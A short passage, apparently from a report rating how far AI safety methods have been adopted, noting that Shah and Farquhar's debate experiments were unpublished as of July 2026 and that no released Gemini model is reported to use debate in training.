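That result is theoretical. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the team had not yet published its experiments with debate, which make up most of its recent work on the method. They report no use of debate in training a released Gemini model, so the evidence shows only continued research, the third of the four levels. Without the experiments, debate's accuracy cost cannot be compared with that of the other methods, and there is no figure for the computation and judging time debate would add to each training run.
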